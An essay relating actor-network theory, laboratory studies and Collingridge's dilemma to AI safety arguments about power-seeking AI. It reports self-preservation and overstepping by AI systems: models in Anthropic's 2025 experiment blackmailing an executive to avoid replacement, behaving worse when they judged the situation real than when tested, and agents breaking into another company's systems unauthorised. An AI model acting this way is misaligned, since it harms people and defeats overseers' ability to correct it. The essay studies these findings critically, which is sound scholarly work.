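Scholars of imaginaries have little to say about whether a machine with the wrong goal would gather resources and push people aside. Actor-network theory (ANT) is more directly relevant to that question because its founders wanted to explain how anything becomes powerful.

### How an actor grows

In ANT, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. The test is to remove or replace the thing and see whether the outcome changes. Latour (1994), in *On Technical Mediation*, used the American dispute over guns as an example. One side says that people kill people, the other that guns do. Latour thought that the person and the gun act together and change each other. Someone who wanted only to hurt an enemy may come to want to kill him after picking up a gun.

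Latour called the series of steps towards a goal a "program of action". Engineers can build such a programme into an object. In FutureLearn's account of Latour, a speed bump changes the driver's aim from protecting people to protecting the car's suspension. Such a change of goal is one form of what ANT calls translation. People also resist these programmes. Annoyed by a car that would not start until he fastened his seat belt, Latour had his mechanics disconnect the sensor.

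Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, set out three rules for studying controversies. The analyst takes no side, explains all the parties' views in the same terms, and does not decide beforehand what is natural and what is social. Callon divided biologists' attempt to farm scallops in St Brieuc Bay into four moments of translation.

1. Problematisation: the biologists defined the problem so that everyone needed them. The fishermen wanted a lasting income and other scientists wanted knowledge, and the biologists argued that both depended on learning whether the larvae would attach themselves to collectors.
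2. Interessement: they tried to hold their allies in these roles and cut them off from competing influences. The collectors sheltered the larvae from currents and predators, and meetings with the fishermen were meant to do something similar.
3. Enrolment: the parties accepted their roles after a good deal of bargaining. The biologists changed the depth and material of the collectors until enough larvae attached themselves.
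4. Mobilisation: a few larvae and a few fishermen's delegates came to stand for all the others. The biologists turned them into tables and graphs and spoke on everyone's behalf.

The biologists had power only while the larvae and the fishermen went along with them, and lost it when both stopped. Callon and Latour (1981), in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, had already applied this idea to states and companies. They asked how an actor becomes large by bringing others into line, rather than assuming that states and companies are a larger kind of thing than a person.

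### The argument that AI would seek power

The prediction that a capable machine would seek power rests on the idea that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave this idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of useful means also includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and becoming more intelligent. Bostrom combined this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not pursue anything that people value.

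In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that each step of his version of the argument would hold by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had come true.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what it takes to gain power | 65% |
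| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

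Most of the philosophical dispute concerns whether a system would seek power just because power would be useful to it. Burglar's tools would be useful to many people who never consider buying them, because burglary is risky or because they want other things more. A machine might likewise have a modest goal that it can reach without seizing power, or judge that an attempt to seize power would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for the argument that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad, a philosopher, criticises the argument on its own terms, so safety researchers can answer him by supplying a better defence.

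ANT scholars could contribute more to Carlsmith's fifth step. If power consists in the cooperation of others, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have to secure and keep the cooperation of power stations, chip factories, banks and many people. Safety researchers could use Callon's moments to ask which of these allies a system would need, how it might hold them and which could defect. Many already discuss whether an AI system could hire people, deceive them or break into their computers. Callon's scheme would also lead them to ask how long such an arrangement could last. The scallop farm suggests that such arrangements can fall apart quickly, though some empires kept unwilling allies under control for centuries.

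### Blackmail without a motive

A 2026 article in *Thesis Eleven*, a journal of social theory, takes the term "power-seeking" from AI safety and applies it to chatbots already in use. In this debate, ideas usually move the other way, from STS to AI safety. ANT can give a definite meaning to the claim that these chatbots seek power. A company presents its chatbot as the way to get a question answered or a report written. It makes the chatbot free or builds it into software that people already use, and they reorganise their work around it. Eventually the company can cite usage figures and speak for what "users" want. These steps match Callon's four moments of translation, and none of them requires the chatbot to have a hidden plan.

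The article discounts the best-known experimental evidence of power-seeking, a study that Anthropic published in June 2025, on the grounds that a language model has no motive. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model managed the email of a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. It read that an executive with different priorities planned to replace it at five that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

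The objection from motive is hard to reconcile with ANT. A speed bump has no motive, but Latour counted it as an actor because it slows cars down. By the same standard, a model that sends a threat is an actor, whatever goes on inside it. Anyone who says that today's chatbots seek power although they want nothing cannot consistently dismiss the blackmail because the model wanted nothing.

The objection also misses the safety argument. Carlsmith asks whether a system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, not whether it has feelings or desires. An opponent can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that the program is trying to win, even though it has no wish to.

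One possible reply is that ANT gives agency to anything that makes a difference, but "seeking" implies an aim, and a commercial chatbot's aim belongs to the company. The chatbot would then seek power as part of the company's programme of action, whereas the threat to the executive served nobody's programme. This position is consistent, but it makes "power-seeking" a description of companies and does not address Bostrom's worry that a system's behaviour could depart from what its company intends. The blackmail looks like a small example of that, since no developer wanted its model to do it.

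They could also say that Anthropic's researchers helped to produce the blackmail by writing the emails, planting the affair, setting the deadline and leaving the model few other ways to protect its goal. This is a much better objection, and an ANT scholar is well placed to make it. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial, and its own variations on the experiment support this objection. When researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, models almost never blackmailed anyone. When they told Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people or misuse personal information, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Claude also blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55.1%) than when it stated that it was being tested (6.5%).

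Even so, the choice of model affected the outcome. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail the executive in the original scenario, and did so in only 12% of trials when Anthropic adapted the scenario to it. Replacing one element of the network changed the outcome, which is ANT's own test for an actor. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that some models, under pressure, will harm people to protect a goal or themselves. It is weak evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use, and no evidence about whether a system could gain enough power to threaten humanity.

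A safety researcher could use the idea of chatbots as power-seekers to measure what tests of single models leave out, such as how many of a hospital's or ministry's decisions now pass through one company's system and how hard it would be to do without that system. No safety researcher is known to have used the article or replied to it.

### Latour and the machine that breaks free

Latour showed little interest in AI. Venturini (2023), in *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, found only one paper by Latour on the subject, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers. Powers was impressed by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Latour imagined a Turing test for shovelling. Anyone could tell a labourer from an excavator, because the excavator moves far more earth, which is why people build it. He saw no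 reason to conclude from this that the excavator was escaping its makers.

Latour also thought the test was unrealistic because it isolates the machine and the person. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Latour described the match as one between two forms of *Homo sapiens*. Kasparov had centuries of chess tradition behind him, and the computer had stored games and the work of IBM's programmers.

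Venturini, who worked with Latour, extends this to language models, which depend on people who write the texts, label the data, judge the answers, run the machines and pay for them. He concludes that the "singularity", a moment when AI breaks away from its creators, is a myth, since "nothing ever breaks free from anything". He fears the advertising business instead, because companies that make money from people's attention may use AI to produce more of whatever keeps users looking at screens. He writes that people would fight a rogue machine with mathematics and engineering, but that they need laws, economic incentives and political pressure against an industry.

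Other scholars hold similar views of agency. Timaite and Castelle use sociological theory to challenge the common assumption in AI research that agency is a property of an individual system. *The material agency of a large language model* (2025) describes a hidden network of workers, large technology companies and natural resources behind each model, and argues that this changes the questions for AI ethics. Bareis and Ackerl note that writers on existential risk, by contrast, imagine a potentially autonomous AI that seizes control of infrastructure or all of humanity.

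Venturini is right that no AI system exists on its own, but this does not show that no AI system could escape human control, as his argument requires. A dictator depends on soldiers, tax collectors and farmers, who may still be unable to remove him. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 ran on computers that OpenAI owned and paid for, yet they did something OpenAI had not authorised. The safety researchers' argument requires only a machine that people can no longer correct, even if it remains part of the network.

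The dependence could also shrink. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by AI researchers, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions would have less reason to look after human interests, even if no machine plotted against anyone. An ANT scholar might similarly say that the network stays intact while people matter less within it. However, the paper reaches this view through economics and politics and does not build on ANT.

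Some of Venturini's claims about the limits of AI are out of date. He called GPT-4 good at writing but "so-so at reasoning", which was fair in 2023. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad for a gold medal. He also argued that machines can improve by playing against each other only where success is easy to define, as in chess or security attacks. This claim has held up better than he may have expected, but it is awkward for him. Security attacks, programming and much of mathematics all have checkable results, and developers have since trained models on programming and mathematics with automatic checks in place of human judges.

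His account of human judges was already incomplete when he wrote it. In December 2022 Anthropic had published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and a model also compares answers for harmlessness. People still contribute by choosing the principles, but fewer people are now involved.

Mitew's *Eldritch Agency* applies ANT to Truth Terminal, a chatbot he places between the view of AI as a tool and the view of it as an existential threat. The artist and programmer Andy Ayrey built it and gave it an account on X. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year a stranger created a cryptocurrency based on its jokes, and after the chatbot promoted the currency, its market value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. Nothing suggests that Truth Terminal planned this. It gained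 resources because people found it entertaining or hoped to make money, much as Callon's biologists gained influence by making themselves useful to others.

A safety researcher who looks only for strategic planning would miss a case like this. Truth Terminal suggests that safety tests could easily also record the money, access and followers a system gains, whether or not it aimed for them. Venturini's essay has more bearing on regulation than on technical work, and a researcher who accepts it would probably spend more time on the companies' business models. No response to either work from AI safety researchers is known.

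### Aligning a network

Andréa Belliger and David Krieger start from the same theory as Venturini but take the alignment problem seriously. Their *New Perspectives on AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes three tasks: making AI technically safe, preventing its misuse and integrating it into society. They argue that researchers treat AI as a self-contained thing in all three. Nobody expects carmakers to end traffic jams and reckless driving by improving the car, because these also depend on roads, laws and drivers. For the same reason, Belliger and Krieger think alignment means designing a whole network of developers, users, companies, regulators and machines. They find it remarkable that this basic insight of STS has not entered the alignment debate.

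Belliger and Krieger propose an adaptation of constitutional AI. Anthropic took its principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Belliger and Krieger object that words like "fairness" are too vague and disputed to guide a machine, and would replace such values with rules of procedure. One rule, "taking account of", requires the network to look for everyone and everything that could affect it or be affected by it. Others would turn those affected into participants, set priorities among them, balance local needs against global ones and separate powers so that no part of the network dominates. The constitution would also include rules for revising it.

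They cite Latour and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that modern democracies make decisions acceptable through procedures rather than shared morality. They also share some of the continental doubt about mastery. They say that if machines became independent partners, people would have to give up prediction and control as goals and learn to cooperate with them. Safety researchers are unlikely to accept this without evidence that the machines would cooperate too.

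Some of the replacement values are hard to distinguish from the old ones. Including everyone affected and preventing the concentration of power are political ideals, and many governments reject them. Belliger and Krieger define good AI as a network that "constructs information well", but someone still has to say what counts as constructing it well.

They also dismiss Bostrom's argument too quickly. They say his example of a machine that destroys the world to make paper clips works only because the machine is stupid and knows nothing about the context. But under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could carry on even though it understood that people object. In Anthropic's experiment, some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. These models had counted the executive as a stakeholder, and they used what they knew about him against him.

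Belliger and Krieger also suggest that a machine without a body would probably feel no need to protect itself or control resources. That would follow if self-preservation came only from biology, but Bostrom argues that a machine with a goal has a reason to protect itself, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. Belliger and Krieger seem to partly accept this, since they write in a footnote that an AI with general intelligence "would certainly not let itself be locked up".

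Belliger and Krieger's procedures are still the easiest of these ideas to test. A safety team could add "taking account of" to a model's written principles, have the model list everyone its plan would affect before it acts, and run the blackmail scenario again. If the blackmail rate fell no further than it did with a plain instruction not to harm people, the procedure would have added nothing. The test would leave out most of what Belliger and Krieger want, because they intend the procedures for companies and regulators as well as for models. No developer is known to have tried this test.

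## The AI safety community studied as a culture

Belliger and Krieger wanted to change how safety researchers design AI. Other scholars have studied the researchers themselves, much as Bruno Latour studied the staff of a hormone laboratory. These scholars ask how the group produces its knowledge, who joins it and who funds it.

### Knorr Cetina's epistemic cultures

*Laboratory Life* was one of several laboratory studies from around 1980. The Austrian sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina wrote another, *The Manufacture of Knowledge* (1981), after a year among scientists in Berkeley who worked on plant proteins. The scientists made many choices for local reasons, such as which instrument happened to be available, and left those reasons out of their published papers.

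In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Knorr Cetina compared two sciences. At CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, hundreds of physicists worked for years on a single detector. They could not handle the particles directly, so they put much of their effort into studying the detector's errors and blind spots. The molecular biologists she observed worked at their own benches with material they could touch. When an experiment failed, they seldom investigated why, and instead tried variations until one worked. Both groups produced reliable results, but through different arrangements. Knorr Cetina used the term "epistemic culture" for the arrangements that determine "how we know what we know" in a given field.

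Knorr Cetina's continental source was Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people encounter the world as a connected order of self, others and things. She argued that a laboratory rearranges this order. Scientists there do not have to take an object as it is, where it is or when it happens. For example, an astronomer with stored digital images can study a star at noon. Knorr Cetina turned Merleau-Ponty's general account of perception into a question about research methods that an observer could answer by watching people work.

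### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) applies the concept of epistemic culture to people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. It examines how this community forms and sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. The article appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet studies journal *First Monday*.

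Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, explained the origin of the project in a podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had kept meeting members of a close-knit group interested in AI safety, which was then outside the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving the group large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and she expected the group's influence to grow. Some computer science professors used the grants to teach less for a semester and regarded them as ordinary funding. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt that November and the fund closed, but the community kept growing.

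Ahmed and her co-authors traced the AI safety community to three ideas. The first is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, along with its offshoot longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. The other two are existential risk and AI safety itself. In their view, the groups interested in these ideas have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. This term has a different history from Knorr Cetina's "epistemic cultures". The political scientist Peter Haas popularized it in 1992 for networks of experts who advise governments, so the study covers both how the community produces knowledge and how it gains influence.

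They examined four sites.

The first was online community-building, in which researchers post work on web forums without peer review and others quickly build on it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that it listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later at Microsoft and in the British government. She pointed out that AI safety had ranked highly partly because it was neglected, which it no longer was. Most recruits had studied computing, engineering, mathematics or physics, and a few had studied philosophy. They tended to have read the same books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

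The second was AI forecasting, where people put numbers on unprecedented events. One example is Carlsmith's report estimating the risk from power-seeking AI, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was one of the field's largest funders. Open Philanthropy also published critical reviews of the report, including one by David Thorstad, who thought the risk was far smaller.

The third was research papers, which turn the general worry into technical tasks. In Ahmed's account, alignment researchers try to identify people's values, encode them in a system and test whether the system keeps to them in varied conditions.

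The fourth was prize competitions, which attract newcomers and direct their attention. The Future Fund announced an unusual one in September 2022. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from losing control of AGI if AGI arrived by 2070, and promised up to $1.5 million for an essay that moved this estimate far enough up or down. The fund collapsed before the deadline. It was willing to pay for disagreement, but it would also have decided what counted as a good argument.

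Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another, which makes recruiting people hard to separate from producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the forums. People who have followed this path now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues think this gives the community a lasting influence on public debate, despite the criticism it attracts.

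The study is an initial survey of the landscape and leaves parallel communities, such as AI ethics, to others. Knorr Cetina could say what was distinctive about physicists because she compared them with biologists. Without a second community for comparison, a reader cannot tell which habits are specific to AI safety and which are common to young fields whose members feel ignored.

The special issue itself suggests that the AI safety community is not alone in relying on friendly reviewers. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that papers about power in AI had struggled to get published because reviewers called them too negative about the community or too general. The editors therefore asked contributors for their earlier reviews and had them review one another's work. Safety researchers who publish on their own forums could give a similar explanation. This does not discredit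 either group, but it makes reliance on friendly reviewers a poor way to tell them apart.

### One community or a space between fields

Ahmed's own observations complicate the claim that AI safety is a single coherent community. She kept meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise but told her that they liked the people and did not agree with all the ideas. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer asked them to put aside other people's opinions, and found the field more divided than an outsider might think. The 17 were chosen by an insider and are not a representative sample. People can also share an epistemic culture and still reach different conclusions. Physicists who argue about a result, for example, may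 agree completely on how to check it. Still, the interviews are evidence against reading Ahmed's study to mean that everyone in AI safety believes the same thing.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a paper on the programme of the American Sociological Association's August meeting, instead describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments meet. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a field as an arena with its own rewards, such as scientific reputation or profit. People who work between two fields can exchange one reward for the other, for instance by using a doctorate to get a salaried company job. The paper also uses "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for the way groups of physicists cooperated without agreeing on what their shared objects meant.

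The paper combines three studies. A map of co-authorship shows people with mixed credentials connecting academic and commercial research. An analysis of job advertisements shows organisations trying to describe the candidates they want for work whose content is still unclear. The third study identifies four ways in which technical experiments make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible: behavioural signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests.

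Anthropic's blackmail experiment can illustrate all four. The threat to the executive is a behavioural signature, an observable action that stands for a tendency that cannot be observed. The fictional company is a microcosm, a small-scale setting for a large conflict. Even one model sending the threat is an existence proof, since it shows that such behaviour is possible. The deadline and the lack of alternatives make the experiment a stress test.

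Knorr Cetina's account of laboratories helps explain why such experiments are persuasive. Researchers who fear a future machine cannot study it as it is or wait for it to appear, so they make a small version now and run it as often as they like. Astronomers similarly work with images of stars, but they can compare an image with the star, while nobody can yet compare the model in the fictional company with a superintelligence. An existence proof therefore counters the claim that no AI would ever behave like this, but it does not give a probability that a later system will.

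The sociologists regard the field's contradictions as productive and reject the idea that they are signs of immaturity or deception. This does not fit easily with Ahmed and colleagues' description of a community held together by moral conviction. Timing may explain some of the difference. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on funding and publication data, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies began to pay for the work, and venture capitalists invested about $268 million in safety start-ups. If that is right, Ahmed and her colleagues began their study just before the field stopped depending on a few donors.

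### Who read the study

Ahmed gave the opening talk at a workshop on sociotechnical AI safety at Stanford in November 2023, so some safety researchers heard about the work before it was published. When someone posted a link to the article on LessWrong, the few comments were about readability. One reader called the introduction hard to read and could not find the main point, and there was also a suggestion to make small formatting changes. Nobody there disputed the claim that the community's research and recruitment reinforce each other.

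Critics of AI safety used the study more readily. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it for the claim that this culture drives much of today's AI research and policymaking. In journalism, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and that in leaving academia's problems behind they may have lost some of its strengths.

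*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is the most substantial response. In it, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues that alignment needs stricter evidence than the rest of AI research. Most AI researchers show what a system can do on average, but alignment researchers have to show what it will not do, including in rare cases and when it may be hiding its behaviour from its testers.

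Navaie adopts Ahmed and colleagues' description of the AI safety community as one that relies on trust and reputation, is very influential for its size and risks becoming a monoculture. He criticizes Ahmed and colleagues for setting no minimum standard for research, and proposes eight principles as that standard. Researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures, keep a list of known unknowns and obtain at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. They could withhold dangerous details, but a committee would have to sign the decision and outsiders could appeal against it.

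The evidence that alignment research lacks independent checks is thin. Navaie coded ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, but he stresses that the sample was small and that he coded it alone. A more basic problem is that new work in almost any science would do badly on this measure, because a paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has carried out yet. Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but his own table gives averages between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. Full reporting of results did score zero in every group.

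Even so, Navaie, who writes for alignment researchers, names the study and builds part of his proposal on it. He takes over only part of what Ahmed and colleagues offered. They asked who pays for the research and how moral convictions enter its claims. Navaie would have researchers disclose their funding, and he suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important results. But a laboratory could follow all eight principles and still study only the dangers that interest its donors. He also accepts the premise that the critics doubt, that a catastrophe is possible, and gives it as his reason for demanding better evidence.

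One of the eight principles in Navaie's remedy is also based on an older sociological idea, "organised scepticism", which Robert Merton described in 1942 as one of the norms that made science reliable. Much of STS began as a reaction against Merton's account, and laboratory studies replaced general norms with descriptions of what scientists did. Navaie responds to a description of habits by proposing new norms.

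### Whether habits are evidence

Like the studies of hype, the First Monday study leaves open whether the danger is real. Knorr Cetina likewise did not think she had refuted the physicists by describing how they worked.

Ahmed and colleagues claim more modestly that understanding the culture is "crucial to evaluating these claims". The best defence of this view is that people who cannot judge the arguments themselves, such as ministers or newspaper readers, have to rely on how many informed people are worried. The value of that number as evidence depends on how those people came to agree.

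Expert agreement is much weaker evidence when the experts copy one another, as some invented figures show. Suppose an expert would call the danger serious nine times in ten if it were real, and six times in ten if it were not. Each independent expert who calls it serious then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Ten of them multiply the odds by about 58, which should raise a starting estimate of 1% to about 37%. But if nine of the ten merely repeat the first, the ten count as one, and the estimate should rise only to about 1.5%. A study showing that experts read the same books, post on the same forums and take money from the same funders gives a reason to think the right estimate is nearer 1.5%.

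The discount reduces the weight of agreement but gives no reason to go below the starting point of 1%. It applies less to people who made their careers outside the AI safety community, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Someone convinced by an argument is also doing more than repeating it. The discount also applies to critics of AI safety, to the extent that they too share friends, journals and funders.

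Habits can also explain particular mistakes, and showing this would make a stronger case than discounting the community's claims in general. Ahmed names the anthropologist Diana Forsythe as her model. In the 1980s and 1990s Forsythe studied engineers who built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. The engineers thought of knowledge as explicit rules that they could collect in interviews, so they missed much of what specialists do without being able to state it. Forsythe connected this omission with the finished systems' failures outside a narrow range of cases. Engineers could therefore check her account of their culture against how their systems performed.

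An equivalent study of AI safety would have to connect a habit with an error, for example by showing that forecasters who relied on the same few reports made the same wrong prediction. Some people in the community expect either disaster or utopia within three to five years, and Ahmed wonders whether they will have a new excuse when the time is up. What they say then would be useful evidence about the community's reliability, provided that someone records the predictions now and also counts the ones that come true.

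## The Collingridge dilemma in AI safety

A record of predictions would help people judge forecasters later, but governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows which predictions were right. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Several writers on AI safety and regulation have borrowed his account of it, but most leave out his solution, which bears more directly on whether anyone should build a dangerous machine.

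### The dilemma and the remedy

Collingridge thought that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and can still change the technology, and that these two conditions rarely hold at once. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen what cars would do to the air or to social life. Later generations could see the effects but had come to depend on cars, so change was slow and expensive. Collingridge called the difficulty of foreseeing effects the prediction horn of the dilemma, and the difficulty of changing an established technology the control horn.

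The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become visible as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economy, and that these same steps make it hard to change. Collingridge called the result entrenchment. For example, once other technologies depend on the car, changing the car means changing them too.

Collingridge thought most attempts to escape the dilemma relied on better prediction, and he expected them to fail because people deciding about a new technology do not know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. He therefore recommended "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones that are easy to correct. If such a decision turns out to be wrong, people discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and the harm it causes is small and soon undone. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control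 and to keeping future options open.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes the cases Collingridge worked from, including nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. All took years to complete, came in large units, tied up a lot of capital and needed special infrastructure. Such projects may be economical if they succeed, but mistakes are expensive and slow to correct.

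Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners fear a shortage, so they forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Demand rises as consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast appears correct. Nobody finds out whether people would have managed with less. A similar circle could arise in AI if companies build data centres for a predicted demand and then put AI into every product to use the capacity.

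Collingridge had little faith in experts as a safeguard. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, produced findings that led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted experts to argue openly for opposing positions, and he wanted the groups with an interest in a technology to share power, "each having a veto".

### Popper's influence

Genus and Stirling trace the remedy to Karl Popper's fallibilism, the view that any belief may be mistaken and that knowledge grows when criticism exposes errors. Collingridge applied this to decisions, rejecting the "justificationist" model, in which a decision is rational only if the decision-maker can fully justify it in advance. Nobody can do that, so he thought a rational person prepares to be wrong. His other main source was Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist who argued that governments do best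 by "muddling through" in small steps, while the people affected bargain and adjust to one another.

Neither source belongs to continental philosophy. Popper was born in Vienna, but he attacked Hegel and quarrelled with Theodor Adorno over the methods of social science. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge argued both against government by experts and against politicians decreeing what scientists should do, and that Jürgen Habermas also objected to both models. There is no evidence, however, that Collingridge drew on Habermas. Collingridge also differed from Heidegger on the central point, since he wanted people to control technology better, while Heidegger thought the wish to bring everything under control was itself the danger.

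Genus and Stirling reread Collingridge because he is popular in work on responsible innovation, a policy movement that asks researchers to anticipate the effects of their work and involve the public. They found that this literature often cites the dilemma but engages little with the rest of his argument. They propose recovering from that argument a list of qualities to look for in a technology and its development: inclusion, openness, diversity, small steps, flexibility and reversibility.

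Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge for not saying how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how weak groups could influence decisions against powerful ones. They add that his preference for small steps is awkward where a problem calls for fast, large-scale change, as with climate change. They find the word "control" dated, and suggest that "care" or "solidarity" might express his advice better. Collingridge did not use these words himself, but they would bring him nearer to the continental critics.

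### An invented example

Some made-up numbers illustrate the dilemma. A regulator has to decide whether to change a new technology that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If it is harmful and she leaves it alone, it will do 100 units of damage after year 4. If it is harmless and she changes it, society loses benefits worth 100 in addition to the cost of the change. Her evidence is no better than a coin toss in year 0 and perfect by year 4. The cost of changing a rigid design doubles every year, while changing a flexible design always costs 10. The last two columns give the expected total cost if she makes the best choice she can in that year.

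| Year of decision | Chance that the evidence is wrong | Cost of changing the rigid design | Expected total, rigid | Expected total, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 30% | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | 10% | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 0% | 160 | 50 | 5 |

With the rigid design in year 2, if the technology is harmful, she detects the harm nine times in ten and loses 40, and misses it one time in ten and loses 100, for an average loss of 46. If the technology is harmless, she changes it by mistake one time in ten and loses 140, for an average loss of 14. The two cases are equally likely, so her expected loss is 30.

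With the rigid design, she does nothing in year 0 because her evidence is uninformative, and nothing in year 4 because changing the technology would cost more than the harm. Her best year to act is year 2, even though one verdict in ten is still wrong. With the flexible design, she does best by waiting until year 4, and her expected total is 5 instead of 30. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 25 extra for flexibility.

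Croy objects that nobody has such a table at the start. If nobody could foresee air pollution in 1908, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. A developer who knows that flexibility is expensive, but not how bad the mistakes will be, cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for, and the mistakes may turn out to be trivial. Someone racing to find a cure for AIDS might reasonably choose a faster, less flexible route.

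Croy rejects the choice between knowing too little and knowing too late. Most technologies are somewhere in between. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. He recommends that when people know little, they pursue several designs at once and make sure some are easy to correct. This is less demanding than Collingridge's rule, and a government could follow it without knowing the numbers in the table.

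### What AI writers took from Collingridge

Safety researchers take up the dilemma most clearly in a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, written at the French Center for AI Safety. Its chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains the dilemma in a short optional box, which describes both horns accurately but does not mention corrigible decisions.

The box appears in Grey and Segerie's discussion of accidents, which includes a good example of an easily corrected mistake. While training a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers accidentally reversed a plus or minus sign, and the model learned to produce the most offensive text it could. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished, but they lost little more than a night's computing. Grey and Segerie also recommend releasing systems in stages, which lets developers find mistakes while few people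 depend on the product. Collingridge would have approved, but they present staged release as standard safety engineering and do not connect it with him.

The dilemma fits another part of Grey and Segerie's chapter better. They describe "enfeeblement", in which people hand one task after another to AI until they no longer have the skills to manage without it. Each step makes the next more likely, and by the time the loss is obvious, going back may be practically impossible. They also expect the concentration of power in the few companies that can afford to train the largest models to be nearly impossible to reverse. Both are cases of entrenchment, and they write of "entrenched" power structures, but they do not connect either case with their box on the dilemma.

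Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, starts from the dilemma and claims to formalise it. Yao borrows the rule from risk analysis that the more deaths an accident could cause, the less often people will accept it. If *D* is the damage an AI system could do, the acceptable probability of catastrophe is proportional to *D*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is at least 1. As systems become more capable, *D* grows without limit, so the acceptable probability falls towards zero, and so does the error that developers can allow in aligning the system. Yao then argues that checking for such small errors becomes computationally infeasible as systems grow more capable.

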